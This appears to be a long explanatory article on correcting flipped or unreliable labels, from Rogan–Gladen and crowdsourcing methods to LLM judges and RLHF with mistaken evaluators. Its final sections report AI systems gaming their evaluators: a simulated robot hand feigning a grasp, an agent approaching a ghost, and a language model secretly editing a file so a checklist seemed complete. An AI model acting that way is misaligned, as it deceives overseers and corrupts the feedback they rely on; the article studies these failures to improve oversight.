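| 0.2 or 0.8 | about 2.8 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 25 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 100 |
| 0.5 | no correction exists |

The same factor appears in a theorem by van Rooyen and Williamson about how quickly a classifier can learn from flipped labels. They also extend the corrected loss to all reconstructible rules, including those where a person names several possible answers instead of one.

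Natarajan and colleagues assumed that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, which excludes inverters, although their equations hold for any r except 0.5. Their experiments show the effect of the growing variance. On 270 heart records, a classifier trained with the corrected loss was right about 83 per cent of the time when they flipped 20 per cent of the labels, and 57 per cent of the time when they flipped 40 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 56 per cent of the time. On an artificial problem with two cleanly separated groups, a classifier trained the same way was still right 98.5 per cent of the time when they flipped 40 per cent of the labels.

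If both colours have the same flip rate, a learner that only has to pick the best of several classifiers only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 0.5, as it did for the colour of a single block. If the flip rates differ, their exact values matter. For example, if a person calls 40 per cent of red blocks "green" but never mislabels a green block, a classifier that predicts the label the person is more likely to give will predict "red" only when the block has at least an 83 per cent chance of being red.

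Another method corrects the predictions instead of the loss. The classifier estimates the probability that a block is red, the program converts this into the probability that the person will say "red", and training compares the result with the label. With r = 0.9, a 95 per cent chance that the block is red becomes a 14 per cent chance of the label "red". This avoids dividing by a small number, but at r = 0.5 every prediction becomes 50 per cent and the classifier still learns nothing from the labels.

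### Correcting language models that act as judges

AI developers now apply these corrections to machines as well as people. They often have a language model grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grading model makes systematic errors, so developers also collect human grades for a small *calibration set* of answers and use them to estimate how often it is wrong.

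*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies Rogan and Gladen's formula to such grades. In its example, a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones. The raw scores overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. A model that is right half the time scores 60 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 84 per cent.

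Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They had language models judge the same pairs, treated the human votes as the truth, and tried to recover the ranking of six models by win rate. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen calibration sets.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Correct order from raw scores | Correct order after correction |
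|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the first two judges but hurt the third, GPT-4.1, whose raw ranking was already good. With few human votes, the estimates of GPT-4.1's error rates were so imprecise that using them distorted the ranking more than the errors themselves did. The correction helped GPT-4.1 too after more calibration.

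Since the method needs human votes anyway, a developer could average those votes and drop the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than that average, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, its accuracy must be above about 85 per cent. The formula is symmetric, so an accuracy below about 15 per cent would also work. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

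Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found even larger uncertainty. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with fewer than 50 human votes for each calibration. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so dividing by J squared multiplied the variance by 5 to 51. The 90 per cent confidence intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average, for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

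Better methods cut the width to between 0.27 and 0.30. One of them, called PPI++, starts from the average of the human votes and adjusts it:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the calibration set)

λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. It is close to zero for a judge that guesses, so the estimate then comes almost entirely from the human votes. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the best λ has the same sign as J, so it is negative for an inverting judge. If such a judge gives higher marks on the large set than on the calibration set, the method lowers the estimate.

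Unlike Rogan and Gladen's older formula, PPI++ relies on the calibration set being a representative sample. In simulations, Lee and colleagues changed the share of correct answers in the calibration set while keeping the judge's error rates the same. Rogan and Gladen's formula stayed accurate, but a simpler relative of PPI++ became biased.

The older formula also works with more than two grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of 1,000 conference papers that overused the middle grades of a six-point scale. The judge gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers, when 250 deserved it. The learner estimated the judge's six-by-six confusion matrix from 200 papers and inverted it, which gave a corrected count of about 265.

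### Errors that depend on the case

All these corrections assume that one confusion matrix describes every case. Suppose the screen shows colours correctly in bright light and swaps them in dim light, and that half the blocks of each colour pass in bright light and half in dim light. The overall flip rate is 0.5, so a learner that uses a single matrix can learn nothing about the colours from the reports. If it knows the light level for each block, it can invert the reports made in dim light and get every colour right.

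Using one matrix can also make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.048 higher. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers, and both were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

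| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, calibrated separately | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made its lead about two or three times as large. Subtracting the same f from both scores and dividing by the same J widens the gap but keeps the order unchanged if J is positive. For example, dividing Mistral Large's raw gap of −0.127 by its J on Qwen's answers gives −0.33. The confidence intervals for both shared estimates excluded zero, so a developer who relied on them would have been confident in the wrong winner.

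Separate error rates removed that false confidence but left intervals about one unit wide. PPI++ found the right winner but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before applying the same correction to both, but on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the check found no clear difference and the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that appeared statistically significant.

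If the learner knows what the errors depend on, it can group the cases accordingly and use a separate matrix for each group. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. At the extreme, every case has its own flip rates, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the formula for this, which is Rogan and Gladen's with s and f varying from case to case. Where s and f are equal, the labels carry no information about that kind of case, even if they are reliable elsewhere.

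Knowing those error rates is the harder problem. Suppose people label 70 per cent of photographs of a certain kind "red". It could be that 70 per cent of the blocks are red and every label is correct, or that all the blocks are red and 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. Clear cases can help to decide between these explanations if a single matrix of error rates applies to all photographs, but not if the rates can change freely from one photograph to the next.

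In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) count the unknowns when errors depend on both the person and the item. By their formula, 10,000 pictures with ten possible categories and three labels per picture leave at least 3 million numbers to estimate from 30,000 labels. They make the problem manageable by assuming that similar people make similar mistakes and by training a neural network to predict each person's confusion matrix from the picture.

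## How can the learner find out what the reporting rule is?

A learner can't work out the reporting rule from one person's reports alone. Suppose red and green blocks are equally common and the person is perfectly consistent. The learner considers the person equally likely to be accurate or inverted. The person then says "green".

| Block | Person | What the person would say | Probability before the report | Probability after "green" |
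|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Accurate | "red" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Red | Inverted | "green" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Green | Accurate | "green" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Green | Inverted | "red" | 0.25 | 0 |

Even after reports about a thousand other blocks, the block is still as likely to be red as green, and the person is still as likely to be accurate as inverted, because an accurate person and an inverter both say "red" about half the time. If the learner starts out 80 per cent sure that the person is accurate, it stays 80 per cent sure however many reports arrive. It knows that the reports are either all correct or all wrong, but not which. Preferences have a similar symmetry, since someone who likes red blocks but sees the colours swapped makes the same choices as someone who likes green blocks and sees them correctly.

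The symmetry breaks if the learner knows from another source that one colour is more common. If one block in four is red, an accurate person says "red" a quarter of the time and an inverter says it three quarters of the time. Three reports of "red" and seven of "green" then multiply the odds that the person is accurate by 3⁴, or 81.

### Anchor items

The most direct solution is an *anchor item*, a case whose true state the learner already knows. Suppose the learner puts a red block under the camera. If a perfectly consistent person calls it "green", that person is an inverter, and the learner can decode all thousand earlier reports.

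If the person does not always follow the rule, the learner needs a few more anchors. Suppose the person is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and the learner is 80 per cent sure that it is 90. Each wrong answer about an anchor divides the odds of 90 by 9. The learner's confidence in 90 falls from 80 to 31 per cent after one wrong answer, to 5 per cent after a second, and to about half of one per cent after a third.

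Three colour names can be permuted in six ways, so a learner that knows the person permutes them consistently needs an anchor for two of the colours and can infer the third. If the rule could be any confusion matrix, the learner has to estimate every row. For example, if the person gives a particular answer to red blocks 90 per cent of the time, the learner could estimate that frequency from a hundred known red blocks with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

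The anchor also has to fall under the same reporting rule as the unknown cases. Smullyan's insane inhabitants disbelieve every truth, so a visitor could identify an honest one by asking whether two and two make four. That question would not reveal a faulty screen, because the person using the screen would still answer correctly. Similarly, a test in bright light would not reveal a screen that fails only in dim light.

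A task can supply its own anchors, as the game's rewards did for the agent that estimated its trainers' consistency while playing Pac-Man. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) applies this idea to a robot whose teacher gives instructions by gesture. The robot isn't told what the gestures mean, but it has a reward function that measures how well it is doing. Once it has found the best action in one situation, it can infer what the teacher's gesture there meant and follow the same gesture in situations it has not yet explored. The instructions sped up the robot's learning.

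### Agreement between people

A learner without anchors can compare several people's reports about the same items. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts by guessing the true states, for example by taking the majority vote on each item. It estimates each person's confusion matrix by comparing their reports with those guesses. It then uses the matrices to estimate the true states again, giving more weight to people whose reports are more informative, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

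Suppose A, B and C each label the same 100 blocks, half of them red, and each person errs equally often on both colours. A and C agree on 90 blocks, and each agrees with B on only 10. Only one set of counts fits these figures.

| Who says the same word | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| A and C, against B | 85 |
| All three | 5 |
| A and B, against C | 5 |
| B and C, against A | 5 |

The learner can start by treating the majority vote as correct. A and C each match it on 95 blocks and B matches it on 15, which gives a first estimate of each one's accuracy. Where A and B outvoted C, the reports from A and C cancel because their estimated accuracy is the same. B seems to be right only 15 per cent of the time, so B's report is evidence against the word B used, and C was probably right. By the same reasoning, A was probably right where B and C outvoted A. Revising these blocks' answers lowers B's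 estimated accuracy to 6.5 per cent. The next round lowers it to 5.5 per cent, and the estimates settle at about 5.3 per cent for B and 94.7 per cent for A and C.

For errors as simple as these, the learner can also calculate the answer directly. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, describe each worker by a *skill* that, with two possible answers, is

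s = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is Youden's J again, since each person's error rate is the same for both colours, and it is negative for an inverter. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, it follows that

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

In the example this gives three equations:

s(A) × s(C) = 0.8

s(A) × s(B) = −0.8

s(B) × s(C) = −0.8

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s(A)² = 0.8, so A's skill is either 0.894 or −0.894. C's skill has the same sign as A's, and B's has the opposite sign. Either A and C are right about 95 per cent of the time and B about 5 per cent, or the reverse.

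Both solutions predict the same pattern of agreement, so more blocks would not help the learner choose between them. The iterative method reached the solution in which B is the inverter only because it started with the majority vote. If it had started with the reverse of each majority vote, it would have reached the other solution. When A and C say "red" and B says "green", one solution gives odds of about 5,800 to 1 for red, and the other gives the same odds for green.

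The learner started with three people of unknown reliability and now knows from the comparison that all three are informative and that B's reports need the opposite treatment from those of A and C. One anchor item, or one person whom the learner already trusts, would settle whether to reverse B's reports or those of A and C. Assuming that most people are right more often than not would also settle it, but that assumption would fail if A and C both had faulty screens and B had a working one.

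Two people would not have been enough, because an agreement rate of about 90 per cent could come from two people who are each right 95 per cent of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 90 per cent of the time. There are also more ways to relabel the states when there are more than two possible answers. With three colours, six solutions fit equally well unless the learner knows something else about the colours or the people.

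The method also depends on people making their mistakes independently. If all three watch the same faulty screen, they will almost always agree, and a learner that assumes most people are accurate will trust them all.

### Annotators who try to mislead

A person who always reports the opposite of the truth is predictable, so someone who wants to corrupt the data can do more harm by being less consistent, for example by telling the truth about most items and lying about a few, or by coordinating with others. Ma and Olshevsky mention business owners who have an incentive to post fake reviews.

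*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows adversaries to cooperate and to behave in any way, provided they don't see the honest annotators' answers. Its method uses the rates at which pairs of annotators agree. With K possible answers, a list of K² numbers can represent each honest annotator, and the rate at which two honest annotators agree is a product of their lists. This gives the table of agreement rates a simple structure that adversaries generally don't share, and the method uses that structure to divide the annotators into two groups.

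The learner can't tell from the agreement rates which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore either add one trusted annotator or assume that more than half of the annotators are honest. With a trusted annotator, the method can in principle handle a crowd in which most people are adversaries, although it needs more than K² honest people when there are K possible answers, so at least five for two answers and at least ten for three. It then combines the adversaries' answers into a single set of labels and treats that set as one extra annotator. This limits the influence of a large group of adversaries while still letting the learner use whatever information their answers contain.

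Ma and Olshevsky instead limit the influence of extreme values. To estimate a worker's skill, their algorithm divides the worker's agreement score with each colleague by that colleague's own estimated skill. It discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest results, averages the rest, and repeats the process for everyone. They proved that this recovers the skills of the ordinary workers if and only if there are few enough adversaries among any worker's colleagues and enough overlap between the workers' tasks. When they added corrupted workers to real datasets, the algorithm did better than twelve existing methods. It resolves the symmetry in another way, by looking only for positive skills, which assumes that ordinary workers do better than chance.

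### Consistency over a task

Sometimes one person's feedback is enough without any anchor, because the person is pursuing a single goal. The keypad in *IFTT-PIN* (Grizou, 2022) relies on this. It shows the digits 0 to 9, five in yellow and five in grey, and the user indicates the colour of the digit they want to enter. The colours change after each answer until only one digit fits all the answers.

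In other researchers' earlier version of this keypad, each button had a visible colour. Grizou replaced the two coloured buttons with nine black ones and let users decide privately which mean yellow and which mean grey. The machine has to infer both the digit and the meanings of the buttons. It could learn the meanings by having the user enter a known digit such as 1, an anchor item, but this isn't necessary. The only assumption is that the user gives each button the same meaning on every click.

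For each possible digit, the machine works out what every click would have meant if the user wanted that digit. It rules out a digit when the same button would have had to mean both colours. Grizou illustrates this with a simplified case in which the user can only want 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| If the user wants | After one click | After four clicks | After eight clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top-left button means yellow | Middle button would mean both colours, so 0 is out | |
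| 1 | Top-left button means grey | Middle button means yellow | Top-left button would mean both colours, so 1 is out |
| 2 | Top-left button means grey | Middle button would mean both colours, so 2 is out | |
| 3 | Top-left button means yellow | Middle button means grey | Every button still has one meaning |

After one click, every digit is possible. By the fourth click, the user has pressed the middle button twice. Digits 0 and 2 had a different colour each time, so a consistent user can't want either. Digits 1 and 3 each kept the same colour on both clicks, so they remain possible, even though they imply opposite meanings for the button. By the eighth click, only 3 is left. The machine has then also identified the colour of each button the user has pressed, so the next digit takes fewer clicks.

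This works because all the clicks are about the same digit, whereas each report in the earlier example was about a different block. The machine also has to change which digits share a colour. If 1 and 3 always had opposite colours, the clicks would fit a user who wants 1 just as well as a user who wants 3 and has the meanings reversed, which is the original symmetry, and no number of clicks would remove it. Each time, the machine picks the colours that should identify the digit fastest.

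Strict elimination assumes that the user never presses the wrong button. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes a more general principle, which is to choose the goal that makes the user's signals most consistent. For each possible goal, the machine labels the signals as if that goal were the true one, then checks how well a classifier can predict the labels. This also works for signals that vary each time, such as spoken words in a language the machine doesn't know. Earlier researchers had applied the idea to brain signals, which differ so much between people that a device normally needs a tedious calibration session with each new user.

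*IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) tested the keypad on 24 people aged 18 to 24. Participants watched a short video, entered a four-digit code on three kinds of keypad, and came back 7 and 21 days later. These are the results for the last session.

| Keypad | Time to enter four digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 seconds | 4.0% |
| Two coloured buttons | 24.2 seconds | 1.9% |
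| Nine buttons with private meanings | 38.0 seconds | 3.8% |

People could therefore use buttons whose meanings they had never told the machine, but they took longer. The differences in error rate were not statistically significant. With the private meanings, participants entered 6.3 digits a minute on the first day and 7.9 on day 21. By then, most used only two or three of the nine buttons. Participants still rated this keypad as less usable than either of the others.

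McConkey and colleagues also asked participants to work out other people's codes from video recordings. In five minutes, only two people identified any digits entered with private meanings. Seven participants then tried for an hour and decoded about one digit every eight minutes, compared with one a minute when the buttons had visible colours. They arrived at the same method the machine uses, which is to list the digits of each colour at every click, look for a button that the user pressed more than once, and search for a digit that had the same colour at each of those presses.

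### How well people learn a source's errors

Psychologists have also tested whether people learn reporting rules. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine a planet where either a blue or a green policy is better, with equal probability. In each round, a news station showed the opinions of five experts, and participants said how confident they were in each policy. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations, without knowing how the stations differed.

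| Station | Chance that an expert backs blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert backs green when green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% |

The biased station requires the subtlest correction. If its five experts favour blue by three to two, this is evidence for green. The probability of exactly three blue opinions is 0.07 if blue is better and 0.31 if green is better, so the probability that green is better is about 81 per cent.

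In the first experiment, 123 people learned the truth after every round, so each round was an anchor item. At first they did no better than chance with the opposite station. By the end they were inverting its reports and were nearly as accurate as with the helpful one. On average they also noticed the blue bias, though many missed it, and the typical response to three blue opinions was near indifference. Their answers fitted a model of a learner who starts with a mild expectation that stations are helpful and uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the policy and the station together.

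In a harder version, another 111 people saw the opinions of a second panel of five experts instead of the truth. They knew that each expert was right 75 per cent of the time, so the panel served as the trusted source. At first the opposite station misled them, and their accuracy was below chance. By the end of the 28 rounds they were roughly ignoring it. In a final test they inverted its reports on average, but only weakly, and as a group they did not correct for the blue bias.

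The noisy panel made learning harder, but even clear anchors don't guarantee a full correction. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people choose between paintings to sell at auction. Art agencies estimated each painting's selling price. Their estimates varied randomly, but on average some agencies were 3 dollars too high, some were 3 dollars too low and some were unbiased. For 24 rounds, participants saw the agency's estimate and the true price. For the next 48, they saw only the estimate, although their pay still depended on the true price.

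Participants classified 71 per cent of the low agencies and 69 per cent of the high ones correctly, against the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They also corrected the estimates in the right direction, but by too little. Relative to agencies with no bias, they added about 0.95 dollars to the low estimates and took about 1.90 off the high ones, when the right correction was 3 dollars each way. Uncertainty about the bias is unlikely to fully explain the shortfall, although it would make some caution reasonable after so few rounds. The shortfall remained when Vidal-Perez and colleagues allowed for what participants believed about each agency.

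The incomplete correction also affected how participants saw the unbiased agencies. After the rounds without true prices, they tended to think that an unbiased agency was biased in the opposite direction to the agency paired with it. They did not show this tendency at the end of the first 24 rounds, when they had just seen the true prices.

Participants chose the better painting about 6.5 percentage points less often in the first phase, when they could see the true prices, than in the second. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that they were concentrating on the agencies' errors instead of the paintings' values. People who learned more slowly about the paintings in the first phase than in the second were also better at telling the agencies apart.

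### Flipped labels in language models

Researchers can give a language model a similar problem without retraining it by putting examples with swapped labels in the prompt. For instance, they can label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". A model that can classify the reviews without the labels can use each one as an anchor item. If it learns the rule, it will swap the labels on new reviews too.

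Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that this ability depended on model size. As they flipped more of the labels, large models increasingly followed the examples, so their accuracy measured against the ordinary labels fell. Small models kept using the words in their ordinary sense, except on one dataset, where even they followed the flip. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 examples and again found that larger models overrode the ordinary meanings more easily. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt held as many examples as it could.

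Smaller models can follow flipped labels only part of the time. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the ordinary label to about 90 per cent of the film reviews in one collection. After eight flipped examples, it gave the ordinary label to 47 per cent and the flipped label to 53 per cent. Complete inversion would have preserved the information in its answers, but this mixture is little better than a coin toss for judging whether a review is favourable.

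*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separately measured the influence of the words' ordinary meaning and the influence of the examples in four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the ordinary meaning had 1.03 times as much influence as the examples. This ratio fell with each increase in size, to 0.73 in the largest. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to flip three labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

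When a model has already learned that a set of answers can reverse, one piece of evidence can be enough for it to infer that they have. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compared people and language models on a task in which the correct responses reversed without warning. Both got the first question after a reversal wrong. After that one error, they changed their other responses too. On the next question, people were right more than 90 per cent of the time and the models about 80 per cent.

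### Language models and unreliable sources

A model may also have to judge a source from its record. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a source's reports together with some verified results as anchor items. Models with about 70 billion parameters identified lying sources almost perfectly however the question was worded, but their verdicts on honest sources changed with the wording.

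In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), two models kept a running estimate of how reliable each of six advisers was, using feedback on the advisers' answers. The estimates fell as the advisers received more misleading information and became less accurate, but when there was a lot of misleading information, they stayed above the advisers' true accuracy. A learner who overestimates accuracy in this way could come to ignore an inverter's reports, as some people in the harder news experiment did, and never reverse them.

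Knowing that a source is unreliable helps only if a model uses that knowledge. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that misjudge a source's reliability from models that estimate it but don't use their estimate. The models it tested changed their answers only slightly more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. How far they changed their answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

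Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed the need to estimate anything by telling models the source's accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that favoured one of them. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

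3r / (1 − r)

This is 1 when r is 25 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing, and less than 1 when r is lower. If a source's accuracy is zero, the option it suggests must be wrong. But two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, became more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. They moved away from X when the hint was simply that the answer was not X, so they could use negative evidence, but they didn't derive it from the reporting rule. In another test, the hint came from the user's dog, and Qwen wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

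Judging the source in a separate step can help. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of their past exchanges with other AI agents and had them write a profile of each agent's reliability before answering. With this method and further training, Qwen 3-4B did better than a model about eight times its size without the record. The strongest models tested scored nearly perfectly.

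## How does a mistaken belief get read as a preference?

A learner can infer a block's colour from inverted reports without working out why they are inverted, but it needs the reason to infer what the person likes. This is because errors in what the person sees and errors in the words they use need opposite corrections.

### Swapped sight and swapped words

Suppose two cooks are choosing tomatoes, and both want ripe, red ones. One sees the tomatoes only on a faulty screen that swaps red and green. The other sees them correctly but learned English from a phrasebook that swaps the words "red" and "green".

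When the learner shows the two cooks a red tomato and asks its colour, both say "green", and they have the same confusion matrix. But when it asks which colour they want, the cook at the screen says "red" and the cook with the phrasebook says "green". When it asks them to point to the tomato they want, the cook at the screen points to a green one, which looks red on the screen, and the cook with the phrasebook points to a red one.

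To get both cooks a red tomato, the learner has to take the screen user's words literally but reverse the pointing, and reverse the phrasebook user's words but follow the pointing. If it applied the rule it learned from the colour reports to all their words and pointing, it would misread the screen user's words and the phrasebook user's pointing.

The learner could tell these two cooks apart by where they point only if it already knew that both wanted red tomatoes. Otherwise, it would also have to consider cooks who prefer green ones.

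| Cook | Calls a red tomato | Says they want | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty screen, wants red | "green" | "red" | a green tomato |
| Phrasebook, wants green | "green" | "red" | a green tomato |
| Phrasebook, wants red | "green" | "green" | a red tomato |
| Faulty screen, wants green | "green" | "green" | a red tomato |

A cook who wants red tomatoes and relies on the faulty screen gives the same feedback as a cook who wants green tomatoes and relies on the phrasebook. The learner could not tell them apart by repeating the same three questions, but it could by taking away the screen. If the learner then puts a red tomato in the cook's hand and asks its colour, the cook who had relied on the screen will now say "red", and the cook with the phrasebook will still say "green".

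### How the error gets into the reward

A person's choices depend on what they want and on what they believe about the options. Suppose a cook values a red tomato at d points more than a green one, and is choosing between one tomato of each colour. Let q be the probability that the cook gives to each tomato's true colour. The cook then expects the red tomato to be better by

qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

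A learner that assumes true beliefs treats this whole quantity as a difference in reward. Suppose the cook's choices imply a difference of 0.8 points in favour of the red tomato. All three of these cooks would produce it:

| Probability the cook gives to the true colours (q) | Real value of red over green (d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −1 |

The cook with a q of 0.1 prefers green tomatoes and is badly mistaken about which ones are green. A cook who fully trusts the faulty screen has a q of 0, so the difference is −d. The learner then concludes that this cook likes green tomatoes exactly as much as the cook really likes red ones.

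The learner will also predict the cook's next choice correctly, so more choices made at the same screen won't expose the mistake. The harm comes when the learner uses the reward to make its own decisions. It will bring the cook green tomatoes, and keep bringing them after someone repairs the screen, because it has mistaken the effect of the screen's fault for the cook's preference.

Economists have long made a similar assumption when assessing well-being. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes the traditional method, called revealed preference, as observing what people choose and assuming they are completely rational. The cook at the screen chooses sensibly given what the screen shows, but an observer using this method would infer the opposite of what would make the cook better off.

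Mistakes about how the world works have the same effect as mistakes about colours. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and who compares two short clips. The robot takes one step to the left in the first clip, and two steps along a route to the treasure in the second. The person prefers the first because they believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. In fact, the left side is a dead end. If a learner models the grid correctly and assumes the person does too, it can explain the choice only by inferring a large reward on the left.

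Many learners use an even simpler model, in which the person adds up only the rewards inside each clip. If each step costs one point, the clips score −1 and −2, so this model favours the step to the left whatever the person believes. Marklund and Van Roy find that implausible. Someone comparing two clips of a chess game, for example, will think about who is likely to win from the final position. They propose that people judge a clip by

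rewards during the clip + the future reward they expect from where it ends

The expected future reward is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. In the treasure example, the false belief then appears as a high expected future reward for the left edge, and the reward itself can still be assigned to the treasure. Estimating the reward and the expected future reward separately is one way to learn a person's preferences and beliefs together.

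### The robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of RLHF going wrong in this way. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The evaluators wanted the robot to grasp the object and believed it had. But the robot had only held its hand in front of the object, and the learner attached the evaluators' approval to that action. If hovering gets as much approval as grasping and is easier to do, further training will favour hovering.

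OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which corrected the evaluators' belief by helping them judge depth. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest correcting the learner's interpretation of the feedback instead. If the learner accounts for the evaluator's mistaken belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute the approval to holding the ball and learn that grasping is good, even from a clip with no grasp.

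To make that correction, the learner has to know what the evaluator believed. It can't just reverse the feedback, because the approval was sincere and would have been right if the hand had held the ball. It also can't discard every approval of a clip where the hand covers the object, since some of those clips might show real grasps.

Lang and Forré describe later cases with simulated evaluators. In one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model secretly edited a file so that a checklist seemed complete. Letting the evaluator see more would not prevent every such error. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still lack the skill to tell whether it is correct. If the person approves a proof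 with a subtle mistake, a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are true will partly attribute the approval to the mistake.

### Measuring the effect of beliefs on feedback

The robot hand shows that false beliefs can distort training, but nobody had deliberately varied the evaluators' beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues did this in their cartoon elf experiment by telling some people that the ground near the holes was stable and others that it was slippery.

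The researchers generated 20 maps and calculated good routes through each one for both stable and slippery ground. The elf lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole, and gained 10 for reaching the cookie. On slippery ground, an elf on a tile next to a hole slid towards the hole one time in three. The best routes on slippery ground therefore kept away from the holes, while those on stable ground could pass right beside them.

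Each participant saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to maps of one kind. As a baseline, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge and drew some routes. They then received the instructions, gave a second rating, and did the three feedback tasks in random order. In each task, participants gave feedback on five maps, and the researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to those for slippery and for stable ground.

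A *mediation analysis* splits the effect of the instructions on the feedback into a part that passes through the rated risk of slipping and a part that doesn't. It estimates how much the instructions changed the ratings, then how much the feedback changed with the ratings among people who had read the same instructions. Multiplying the two gives the part that passes through the ratings. The estimates below are all in standard deviations.

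| Effect | Maps that looked like grass | Maps that looked like ice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on rated risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Rated risk on feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Instructions on feedback, through rated risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Instructions on feedback, by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The last two rows add up to a shift of about one standard deviation on each kind of map. The rated risk accounts for a little over half of it on grass and a third on ice. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for that part exclude zero on both surfaces (0.29 to 0.92 on grass and 0.15 to 0.55 on ice), but the difference between the surfaces could be due to chance.

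Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether people compared routes, corrected them or placed obstacles. They conclude that a developer can't avoid the problem by switching to another kind of feedback. The study can't rule out modest differences between the three kinds, but all three clearly reflected people's beliefs.

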